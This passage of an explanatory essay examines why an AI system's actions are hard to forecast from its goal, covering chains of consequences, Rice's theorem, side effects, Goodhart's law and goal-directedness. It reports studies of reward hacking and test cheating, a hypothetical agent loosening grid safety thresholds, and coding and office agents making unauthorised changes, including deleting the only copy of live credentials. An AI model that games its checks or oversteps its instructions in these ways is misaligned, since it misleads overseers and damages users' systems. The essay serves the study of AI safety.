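Gallow and Thorstad both ask for more information about the agents that people will actually build. Another commenter on Gallow's draft argued that talk of "most goals" is arbitrary unless it refers to the goals that actual training tends to produce. If that is right, a forecaster should ask how often a particular training method produces a goal that favours taking power, rather than what share of all possible goals do. Even then, people who agreed on the share could disagree about how worried to be. Tarsney thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

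The most useful thing to know about a particular agent is how much it would gain from more power compared with what it already expects to achieve. An agent almost satisfied with a modest result has little reason to risk it, while an agent that always values a larger result much more may find a dangerous attempt to gain power worthwhile. The forecaster would also need to know whether the agent cares about the means it uses, especially how much it minds taking control away from people. Thorstad's whale-saver and the paperclip maximizer may both find power useful, but they could differ completely in what they would do to get it.

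Watching an agent choose might provide some of this information. An experimenter who knew how the agent ranked the three outcomes could offer it options A and B, and learn from its choice whether it valued the middle outcome at more or less than a third of the way from the worst to the best. That would help predict its next choice only if it still valued the outcomes the same way.

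## The case that the consequences of a complex goal cannot be traced in advance

A forecaster might know exactly what a system's goal is and which risks it will take, and still be wrong about what follows from its actions. Each action has consequences, which have further consequences, and these soon involve people and things that nobody thought about when the action began. On this view, the chain of consequences is so long and has so many branches that even a very intelligent planner would have trouble foreseeing the results of its own plan.

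### Merton's five sources

The American sociologist Robert Merton set out the problem in 1936, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. According to Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, sociologists almost unanimously credit this paper with starting their debate on the subject. Merton gave five reasons why people fail to foresee what their actions will lead to:

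- Ignorance: people lack the relevant knowledge. A town might drain a marsh to get rid of mosquitoes without knowing that the marsh protects it from floods.
- Error: people reason badly, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. A farmer might sow on the usual date in a year when the frost comes late.
- The "imperious immediacy of interest": people want one result so much that they don't consider the others. Mickey is so keen to stop carrying water that he enchants the broom before learning how to stop it.
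- Basic values: people do what they believe is right without regard to the consequences, which may undermine the values themselves. Merton's example comes from the sociologist Max Weber. Devout Protestants worked hard and spent little, so they grew rich, and their wealth weakened the austerity that had produced it.
- Self-defeating prediction: people hear a forecast and change what they do. Merton thought Marx's prediction that workers would sink into misery had encouraged them to organise, which slowed the trend he predicted.

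A better planner could avoid some of these failures by reasoning more carefully than the farmer and being less impatient than Mickey. Ignorance is harder to remove, because finding things out takes time and effort, and Merton pointed out that people often have to act before they have finished. He also discussed complexity under ignorance, though Mica lists it separately. When many causes interact, a planner can understand each of them fairly well and still not know what they will do together.

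### How quickly a forecast decays

Suppose a forecaster has a 90% chance of foreseeing each link in a chain of consequences, and errors at different links are independent. The chance of foreseeing two links is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance of foreseeing n links is 0.9ⁿ. The table compares this forecaster with one who is right about each link 99% of the time.

| Links in the chain | Chance of foreseeing all of them at 90% per link | Chance at 99% per link |
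|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

The first forecaster has a better than even chance of correctly predicting chains of up to six links, and the second, chains of up to 68. Making a tenth as many errors therefore lets someone predict chains roughly ten times as long. A superintelligent planner might predict much longer chains than people can, but beyond some length its forecasts would still be mostly wrong.

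Branching makes it even harder to foresee all the side effects of an action. If every event has two consequences that matter, an action has 1,024 at the tenth step and 2,046 over all ten steps. Even with a 99% chance of foreseeing each consequence from the event before it, the chance of foreseeing all of them is about one in a billion.

These percentages are illustrations, and independence is a strong assumption. Mickey's errors might all come from one mistaken belief, such as that the workshop drain is open. In the extreme case, he would have a 90% chance of being right about the whole chain, however long it was. He may also get a link wrong and still predict the result. If he expects the water to reach the cellar by the stairs and it seeps through the floorboards instead, he is still right that the cellar will get wet.

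### What feedback changes

People often complete long projects without having been able to predict every step. They can do this because they watch what happens and correct their mistakes. A thermostat does something similar. Nobody can predict exactly when it will turn on the heating next February, since that depends on the weather and on who leaves a door open, but the room will probably be close to the set temperature.

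The same arithmetic shows how much correction can help. Suppose the broom has a task of 20 steps, and each attempt at a step fails one time in ten. If it doesn't check its work, it finishes the task about 12% of the time. If it checks and can try each step up to three times, a step fails only when all three attempts do, which happens one time in a thousand. It then finishes the task about 98% of the time. The chance that every step works on the first attempt, as originally planned, is still about 12%.

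Feedback can make the route harder to predict. Mickey could predict every movement of a broom that followed a fixed list of steps and ignored its surroundings. If the broom reacted to spills and broken pails, he would have to predict those too. Feedback is still the main reply to pessimism about long chains of consequences, and it supports Yudkowsky's view that people can forecast the result better than the steps.

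The reply depends on the system noticing a mistake while it can still correct it. Wiener's factory owner got his feedback six months too late, and further attempts cannot repair a cracked cauldron. The system also corrects only what it measures, so feedback steadies the intended result but not the side effects.

### Yampolskiy's argument from intelligence

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people can know an advanced system's goal and still be unable to predict its actions. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof that applies the reasoning behind Vinge's principle to a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could accurately predict its decisions would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

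The proof doesn't show how often a person would be wrong, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance by using statistical methods. He suggests, as a rough rule, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system.

Yampolskiy's obstacle differs from Merton's. His proof does not apply to a system that is no smarter than its users, whereas a long chain of consequences would be hard to trace even if the planner and the forecaster were the same person. Both problems could occur together if people failed to predict what a superintelligence would do and it failed to predict the consequences of its actions.

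Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make "100% safe AI an impossibility", though people can still make AI safer. The proof alone doesn't establish that impossibility, because users can be confident that a system is safe without knowing what it will do if everything it can do is safe, as with a chess program that can only choose legal moves.

Yampolskiy would answer that a system with wide access to the world has too many options for anyone to check. He claims that infinitely many paths lead to each desirable state of the world, and that the great majority are unsafe. This is plausible for some goals, but he doesn't prove it. A system also doesn't pick its path at random, so the share of paths that are unsafe is a poor guide to how likely the system is to take an unsafe one.

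### What Rice's theorem rules out

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which does not depend on one mind being smarter than another. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Behaviour" here means what a program outputs for each input, including whether it finishes. The theorem does not cover facts about how a program is written, such as its length.

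Suppose a checker program could tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "full". To find out whether some program A will ever finish, someone could write a new program that runs A with its printing switched off and then prints "full". The new program prints the word only if A finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can work this out for every A, so the checker cannot exist.

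This result covers methods that must work for every program, and doesn't rule out proofs about a particular one. For example, it is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to print "full" will print it. Programmers can also write in a restricted form that makes checking possible, or use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know".

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to AI. The paper accepts that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary AI system always gives acceptable outputs. But an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so if its input is L bits long, someone could in principle test all 2^L inputs. In practice this soon becomes impossible, since an input of 300 bits, less than 40 characters of plain text, has about 10^90 possible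 values. The paper therefore recommends building systems from parts already proved to have the desired property.

Such a guarantee is easy to lose. A language model may always stop after a fixed number of steps, but an agent program that keeps calling the model might never stop. The whole series of answers may also be unacceptable even if each answer is acceptable on its own. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the total number of steps, so that a computer could at least determine whether the series is acceptable.

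In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a proof about a fixed system applies only until the system changes. No algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites its own code, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. The author concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

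That conclusion seems too strong, because it again comes close to inferring that no such system can be certified from the claim that no method works for every system. A particular system might accept a change to its code only with a proof that the new version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses code that carries its own proof, but treats it as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness.

Researchers also disagree about which questions Rice's theorem covers. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) rejects an earlier argument by Alfonseca and colleagues and finds that the theorem can't in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being moral or contained. Fox concludes that deciding such questions may be possible.

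A more basic difficulty is that these results concern a program's outputs, and a flood happens outside the program. Melo and colleagues assume a "judge" function that marks each output as acceptable or not, and an output may be a command to a motor. To mark that command by its effects on the workshop, the function would have to trace the chain of consequences, which Merton thought people often fail to do. Even a perfect proof about the broom's program therefore might not rule out a flood.

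### Steps that do not resemble the goal

The forecasters so far have tried to work forwards from an action. They could instead start from the goal, but they can't safely assume that each step will bring the system closer to it. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley found cases in which this assumption fails badly. A Chinese finger trap is a familiar example, because people have to push their fingers further in before they can free them.

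In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used a genetic algorithm, the kind of program that produced Bird and Layzell's radio, to evolve small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. They compared two ways of scoring the networks. Objective-driven search rewarded a robot for ending its run close to the goal. Novelty search rewarded a robot for ending far from where other robots had ended, regardless of where the goal was. As a control, they also assigned scores at random.

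| Maze | Runs of each method | Solved by novelty search | Solved by objective-driven search | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | Not reported |

In the hard maze, some dead ends lay close to the goal. A robot stuck in one scored better under the objective than a robot that had made progress along the real path, so objective-based search kept breeding robots that got stuck. Novelty search gave little reward for ending in a dead end that other robots had already reached, so it explored elsewhere. Both methods always solved the medium maze, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials, an average of 18,274 against 56,334.

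Novelty search also had an advantage outside mazes. When Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a two-legged robot, those produced by novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those evolved to walk as far as possible. Rewarding distance favoured robots that fell forwards, which is a poor start for learning to walk.

Lehman and Stanley argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves". The steps that lead to such an objective, which they call stepping stones, often look nothing like it. They support this with Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of variations. Users produced recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, but the pictures' close ancestors mostly did not resemble them. When researchers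 set the finished pictures as targets for the same algorithm, it could not reproduce them effectively.

Someone who knew the goal of the objective-driven search in the hard maze, and therefore expected it to succeed, would have been wrong in 37 of 40 runs. Knowing a system's goal helps predict the result only if the system is good enough at finding a way to reach it. This counts against the straight-line assumption and, to some extent, against Yudkowsky's view.

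The experiments are less informative about a system that can plan. The objective was the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring the walls. A score based on the remaining distance along the corridors would probably have led the search around the dead ends. Anyone with a map could have predicted how a successful robot would travel, since most successful robots went directly through the maze. But nobody could easily have predicted the series of unsuccessful robots from which the successful one would descend. The lesson therefore applies better to research and invention, where nobody has a map, than to tasks like delivering parcels.

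Without the outer walls, robots could earn rewards for wandering off in new directions, and novelty search did not outperform objective-driven search by a statistically significant margin. Lehman and Stanley also doubt that novelty search would work directly for tasks such as classifying patterns, and they warn against concluding that it is simply "better".

Lehman and Stanley also tested both methods and random scoring on 360 randomly generated mazes, with shortest paths of between 10 and 100 steps. Novelty search solved the most, but every method did worse on longer paths, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes with paths longer than 80 steps.

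### Chains that people forecast well

Some chains are too short for errors to build up much. A forecaster who has a 90% chance of foreseeing each link still has a 73% chance of foreseeing three in a row, and many everyday links are much more certain than 90%. Someone who puts a pail under a running tap can be almost sure that it will fill and then overflow.

People can also forecast a long chain of events if they have seen it many times. A postal service can estimate when a letter will arrive without tracing it through every van and sorting machine, because it has records of millions of others. Such forecasts become less reliable as conditions depart from those in the records. People could not have used KataGo's excellent record to predict how it would play against an opponent that built rings of stones.

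Physical laws allow even longer forecasts. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because few forces matter and publishing a prediction does not change the moon's motion, whereas Marx's readers reacted to what he published. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that even in a world dominated by AI, people could use the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of a process can be predictable even when nobody can calculate its details faster than by running it.

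Mickey could have used this kind of reasoning to work out how much water would end up on the floor, even though he had no way to list the broom's trips. If the cauldron is already full, the broom brings in another 500 litres and the drain removes 100, the remaining 400 litres will be on the floor, whichever pails the broom uses and however many trips it makes.

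## Why pursuing one objective changes things the objective does not mention

In *Fantasia*, Mickey's instruction to the broom mentioned only a cauldron. He could have worked out how much water would end up on the floor, but only if he had thought to ask about the floor. If people could tell from a system's objective what else it would change, they could foresee side effects without having to think of each one in advance.

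### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The paper argues that an objective about one task in a large environment implicitly gives no weight to anything else, including things it might be harmful to change.

Suppose a robot earns 20 points for reaching a door and loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes 6 steps and breaks a vase, while the route around the vase takes 8. The robot scores 14 on the direct route and 12 on the longer one, so it takes the direct route and breaks the vase. If the designer subtracts more than 2 points for a broken vase, the robot goes around it.

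That penalty protects only the vase. Suppose there is also a 7-step route that tips over a lamp and scores 13. Without the penalty, the robot takes the direct route, which scores 14. The penalty of 5 for the vase lowers that score to 9, so the robot takes the 7-step route and breaks the lamp instead.

The designer could add a penalty for the lamp, then one for the rug. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small simulated worlds for testing safety, calls this approach labour-intensive and brittle. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) similarly argues that a complex environment contains too many kinds of "vases" for anyone to write a penalty for each.

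Someone who knows only the scoring rule can predict that the robot won't give up any points to protect anything, but not what it will break. If they also have a map showing the vase, they can predict the damage exactly. A vase on a high shelf would be safe, since the robot gains nothing by disturbing it.

### Competing for the same resources

Stuart Russell has observed that a system will often push the variables its objective leaves out to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this for a simple model with five assumptions:

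- People care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- The system's objective mentions only some of these attributes.
- All the attributes draw on the same limited resources.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The system keeps raising its score until the score is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective doesn't mention ends at its lowest possible value. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the system could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one the objective does mention, so the state would not be final.

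Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of all four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers give the system an objective that includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows what could happen from one starting point if none of the four can fall below 0.

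| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early changes improve the overall result, because revenue and engagement quality start so low that raising them is worth some loss of diversity. Later gains are worth less than the diversity lost to achieve them. The system's score rises throughout, so anyone watching only the score would miss that the overall result is getting worse.

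A second theorem describes how far total value can fall. It assumes that changing the world in any direction eventually becomes either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly what happens if each further gain in an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it takes. If some unmentioned attribute can also fall far enough, then for any level of total value, however low, the system will eventually bring the world to that level or below it.

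The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, total value can't fall below 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0. A system that ran out of time halfway would have left people better off. The theorem also doesn't cover how long the decline takes.

The assumption about shared resources is the most questionable. If reducing an attribute frees nothing that the system can use, the proof fails, and the system may leave the attribute alone, like the vase on the shelf. Money, energy, land and attention serve many purposes, so the theorem is more relevant to a system that runs a company than to one that walks to a door.

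Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two changes to the model. One requires the system to keep every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was. Any increase in its score then benefits people, but it is hard to make a system preserve many things that nobody has listed.

In the other, people can revise the objective as they go. If the system might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, this guarantees nothing, and the safest choice is to switch the system off at once. But if the system wastes nothing, people can tell it to improve the attributes they currently care about most, watch the results and revise the list. Each small step then makes things better, as long as the system doesn't stop people from revising its objective or change the world faster than they can react.

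### Side effects, gaming and wrongly learned goals

Breaking the vase and cheating on a test are different failures, although both can come from a faulty objective. A system can also learn the wrong goal from an objective that seemed adequate in training. The table compares the vase with Thorstad's examples of the other two failures.

| Failure | Example | What the designer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | A robot reaches the door but breaks a vase on the way | The system did the task but damaged something else |
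| Specification gaming | An agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering | The score is good, but the system did not do the task |
| Wrongly learned goal | An agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them as fast as possible, and caused deforestation elsewhere | Behaviour that worked in training fails in new surroundings |

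These failures need different remedies. A moisture sensor in the soil would prevent the bucket trick but wouldn't protect the vase. Training the tree-chopping agent in places with few trees might teach it restraint, but a robot that has learned its scoring rule perfectly will still break the vase.

A single plan can involve both specification gaming and a harmful side effect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns a reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent games the specification by loosening the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages but, as a side effect, creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

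### More capable systems and faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave early evidence that a faulty objective can become more harmful as the agent pursuing it becomes more capable. They built four simulated environments with faulty reward functions and varied the size of the agents' models, how finely the agents could control their actions, how noisy their observations were and how long they trained.

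The more capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. In some cases, an agent's behaviour changed qualitatively once its ability passed a threshold, and the true reward fell sharply. Steady behaviour below the threshold is therefore little help in predicting what happens above it.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a study of language models, also found a threshold. In its test environment, models visibly exploited the grader only if, when questioned directly, they also showed a measurable understanding of how it could be exploited. Both the exploitation and the understanding appeared only above a certain model size.

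In other studies, however, more capable models cheated less. *SpecBench* (2026) found this for coding agents, but the difference appeared only on hidden tests. Nearly all the models, weak and strong, did well on the tests they could see, and even the best did somewhat worse on the hidden ones. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tested models that work with more than text, found that larger models exploited faulty rewards less. The rate was still 11.9% for its 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward and clean training data.

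These results are compatible if greater ability helps a system find loopholes but also helps it do the real task, so that it needs loopholes less. Gaming should then be most common when a system cannot do the real task. ImpossibleBench is an extreme case, since any pass on its tests is evidence of cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cites cheating rates of up to 76% on this benchmark among leading models.

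Comparisons between models can't separate these effects, because the models also differ in their training. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how researchers test language models, draws no general conclusion about the effect of size. It cites one closer comparison, between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which is the same model trained further with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for scoring well. The exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. This is one pair of models on one test, but it suggests that training a model harder on a score can raise the exploit rate even when the model's size stays the same.

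### Measuring what agents change by accident

A system that rarely cheats may still change things it wasn't asked to change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested for this by giving 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It listed the changes that each request authorised and used a program to compare the list with what the agent did, to find any unauthorised changes. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting might cancel the whole series.

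Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs counted as successful. The second figure is misleading because it includes runs on 45 ambiguous tasks, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. These tasks had no goal for the program to check, so every run on them counted as successful. On the other 156 tasks, agents made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs.

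The paper's figures also imply that more than half of the runs with unauthorised changes on those 156 tasks failed at the task itself. These failures look more like confusion than like a robot taking an efficient shortcut past a vase, so arguments about very capable optimizers explain only some of today's side effects.

Models with similar completion rates could differ greatly in what else they changed. DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Unauthorised changes were also more common when the target was part of a linked structure, such as a recurring series or an email thread (22.1%), than when it stood largely alone (9.4%).

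These figures count actions taken without permission, whether or not they caused harm. A needless comment on an internal ticket counts as a violation, and so does an email to the wrong customer. The researchers also built traps into the tasks, so the rates don't show how often such violations would occur in an ordinary office.

Results for coding agents depend even more on the setting. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 tests across 500 scenarios with harmless requests. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing junk and the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live system. Three of the four agents they show deleted that copy.

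Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its instructions in 27.7% of scenarios when it ran in the agent program Claude Code and in 1.1% when it ran in another, OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands stopping to ask before it continues.

The prompt's wording mattered too. In 76 paired scenarios, another model exceeded its instructions 17.1% of the time when the prompt didn't state what the model was allowed to touch, and never when it did. In a broader test that also varied other features of the scenarios, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points. Human reviewers rejected about a quarter of the violations they checked, all in one type of scenario, so the counts are somewhat too high.

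### Goodhart's law and the breaking point

The recommender's score stopped being a good guide to its value once the system had pushed the score far enough. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, a principle from economics usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the law threatens every general-purpose AI system. They start with what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a system that actually satisfies the objective its developers specified. They give three reasons why this is false in practice:

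- Approximation error: a model of limited size can't represent the perfect solution.
- Estimation error: the training data are only a sample of the situations the system will meet.
- Optimization error: training stops before it finds the best version of the model.

The assumption holds only if all three errors are zero. Even then, the objective would be an imperfect statement of what the developers wanted. Maier and colleagues conclude that some gap between intention and behaviour is inevitable.

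Whether the gap becomes dangerous depends on how large the rare errors can be. Suppose a company uses a system to search business plans and choose the one with the highest score. The values of genuine plans are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and each genuine plan's score equals its value. One plan in 1,000 is a sham that scores 100 but is worth nothing.

| Plans searched | Chance that the winner is a sham | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
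|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 66.9 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 100.0 | Almost 0 |

A wider search finds better genuine plans, but it is also more likely to find a sham, which always scores higher than the genuine plans. If the score were never wrong by more than 1 point, the winner would always be within 2 points of the best plan, and a wider search would stay worthwhile. Mathematical work that Maier and colleagues cite similarly suggests that optimization remains useful when extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure, and can become harmful when the extreme errors are more common.

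Maier and colleagues admit that these results are proven only for particular families of probability distributions, but they think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because an objective leaves so much unconstrained. They add that nobody can find the breaking point beforehand, since this would require a mathematical statement of what people want. The table supports the last claim. If one plan in a million were a sham, the collapse would come only after about a million plans, and the scores of the first hundred would look almost the same as if there were no shams.

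The argument is less convincing as a prediction of disaster. A system that sorts a million photographs and mislabels one violates the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, but that error is no cause for worry. The prediction depends entirely on the claim about large errors, which Maier and colleagues argue for but do not measure.

People may also notice the breaking point as they approach it, even if they couldn't have predicted where it would be. In the second row of the table, a manager who examined every winning plan would find a sham in about one search in ten, while the average value was still high. Checking plans this way would fail if the manager couldn't recognise a sham, if the first one did irreversible damage, or if the system changed as suddenly as some of Pan and colleagues' agents did.

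The three errors can even be protective, because a system that optimizes a bad objective poorly may never reach the extremes where that objective does the most harm. Similarly, Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, an agent of suitably limited ability can do better than an untrained one even when its objective contains little information about what people want.

They also prove that a perfect optimizer needs far more information than that to be safe. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set no higher than what people would get from an untrained system. A perfect optimizer stays above the threshold only if its objective contains at least D/p bits of information about what people want, where p is how likely a capable agent would be to bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, and D measures how far the threshold lies above the value of pursuing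 an arbitrary objective.

This minimum varies enormously with the inputs. If the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective is worth 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes, because they suppose that specifying even one outcome could take terabytes. The conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured. Because the theorem gives only a minimum, 0.3 megabytes might not be enough even under the first set of inputs.

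The proof also assumes that the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another, even if the two differ by only a single spelling mistake. A second theorem lets the agent generalize within a group of similar outcomes, but not from one group to another. People generalize much more widely. Someone who learns that a gardener shouldn't burn the strawberries will guess that burning the raspberries is wrong too.

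Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a "principled limit" on optimization, for instance by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. But if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody knows where to set the limit. A cautious limit might prevent a disaster or might sacrifice useful ability without any benefit, and we can't tell which from their argument.

### How to find out how often side effects are serious

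Researchers first need a common rule for which outcomes count as unintended. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful actions by coding agents, offers a workable one: nobody explicitly asked for the outcome, a careful and competent agent could have done the task without it, it violates a normal expectation, and it arose because the agent misread or overextended its instructions. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete temporary files and it also deletes unrelated files in the same folder, only the deletion of the unrelated files would count.

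They would then have to record how much damage each side effect did and whether anyone could reverse it, since a rate of unauthorised changes gives a stray comment the same weight as a lost database. They should also report successful and failed runs separately, because more reliable agents should cause less serious damage if most of it comes from failed runs, but making agents better at their tasks might not help if most of it comes from successful ones.

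The sample should come from ordinary work as well as from tests designed to trigger failures. Serious failures are rare in ordinary work, so the sample would have to be large. Tang and colleagues found about one breakdown with hard-to-reverse damage per 1,900 coding sessions. At that rate, a company running 10,000 sessions a day would expect about five a day. If a study of 3,000 sessions found no such damage, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence).

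To learn whether ability makes things better or worse, researchers could test several sizes of one model with the same training, tools and permissions. They could then hold the size fixed and vary how long the model trains on a faulty reward. For studies of gaming, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting whether the agent could see the tests or the scoring code, the number of independent runs, how the researchers decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

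## Whether trained AI systems pursue goals consistently enough to be predicted

Predicting a system's behaviour from its goal assumes that the system has a goal and keeps to it. But nobody writes a scoring rule like the broom's into a language model, and the same request can lead to different behaviour from one run to the next.

### Two ways to play noughts and crosses

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move for each position in a table. Both play identically. If the rules change so that anyone who gets three in a row loses, the searching program works from the new rules and still plays perfectly. The second program loses to almost anyone because its table still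 lists the old moves.

Nobody could have told the two programs apart by watching ordinary games. Shah suggests that to call a system goal-directed is to predict that it will do whatever best achieves its goal in new situations. He also suspects that people sometimes describe a system this way only because they don't understand how it works. In that case, they should be much less confident about what it will do in extreme situations.

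### Whether intelligence implies a goal

Yudkowsky argued that a system without self-defeating habits, such as paying for car rides in a circle, will behave as if it had consistent utilities. Shah replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this rules out no behavior. Any policy maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the action the policy would choose in each situation and 0 to every other action. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes such a function, because each twitch has a utility of 1.

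Such a robot could in principle be intelligent, because it could contain an accurate model of the world without ever using it to choose an action. Shah agrees that nobody would build one, but that is because of what people want from AI systems. Intelligence alone doesn't imply that a system has goals.

The philosopher Adam Bales reached a similar conclusion by examining the argument's premises. An agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions, one of which rules out circular preferences, provably acts as if it maximized expected utility. The argument's other premises are that an agent that violates any of these conditions will accept a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose, and that a very capable system would not accept such trades.

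Bales finds no proof that violating one of the conditions, continuity, guarantees a loss. An agent can violate continuity by paying a penny to avoid any risk of a terrible outcome, even one in ten billion. This may be a strange way to spend money, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

He also doubts that capable systems will avoid every exploitable preference. Company boards often decide by majority vote, and if three directors rank three plans differently, a majority can prefer plan X to plan Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Competition has not eliminated such boards. To exploit such a cycle, an outsider would have to know about it and be able to offer the right trades. Lying is an easier way to defraud a company. Making all of a system's preferences consistent also takes effort and computing power that might be more useful elsewhere.

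Bales finds a weaker claim more plausible: making a system capable will push it towards consistent behaviour, especially in situations it is likely to meet. This helps forecasters only a little, because they most need to rely on a consistent goal in situations the system has never met.

### Many kinds of goal-directed system

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that "goal-directed" can describe very different systems. A utility maximizer takes every worthwhile opportunity to get more of what it values, though no physical system can do all the calculation this requires. A thermostat only pushes a room towards a temperature. Grace imagines a housekeeping robot between these extremes, made of a huge number of fixed rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. Someone who read all the rules could predict the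 robot's route. It could keep a familiar house tidy, but it wouldn't search for strange new ways of tidying and might be useless in another house.

Grace therefore questions whether commercial demand for goal-directed systems will produce maximizers. Companies want a system that can work out how to achieve an objective so that people don't have to. But if maximizers do great damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, some of that damage will fall on their owners, who may prefer a tamer system. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. In one of Grace's scenarios, an AI system tries to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting as a manager would, and never considers manipulating everybody's brains.

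In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace argued against Shah that inconsistent systems are still under pressure to become more goal-directed. In her later essay, she adds that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that a system's attempts to repair its preferences might fail. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, and prefer oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a conflict between oranges and pears, and decides to value oranges no more than pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

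### What training and customers reward

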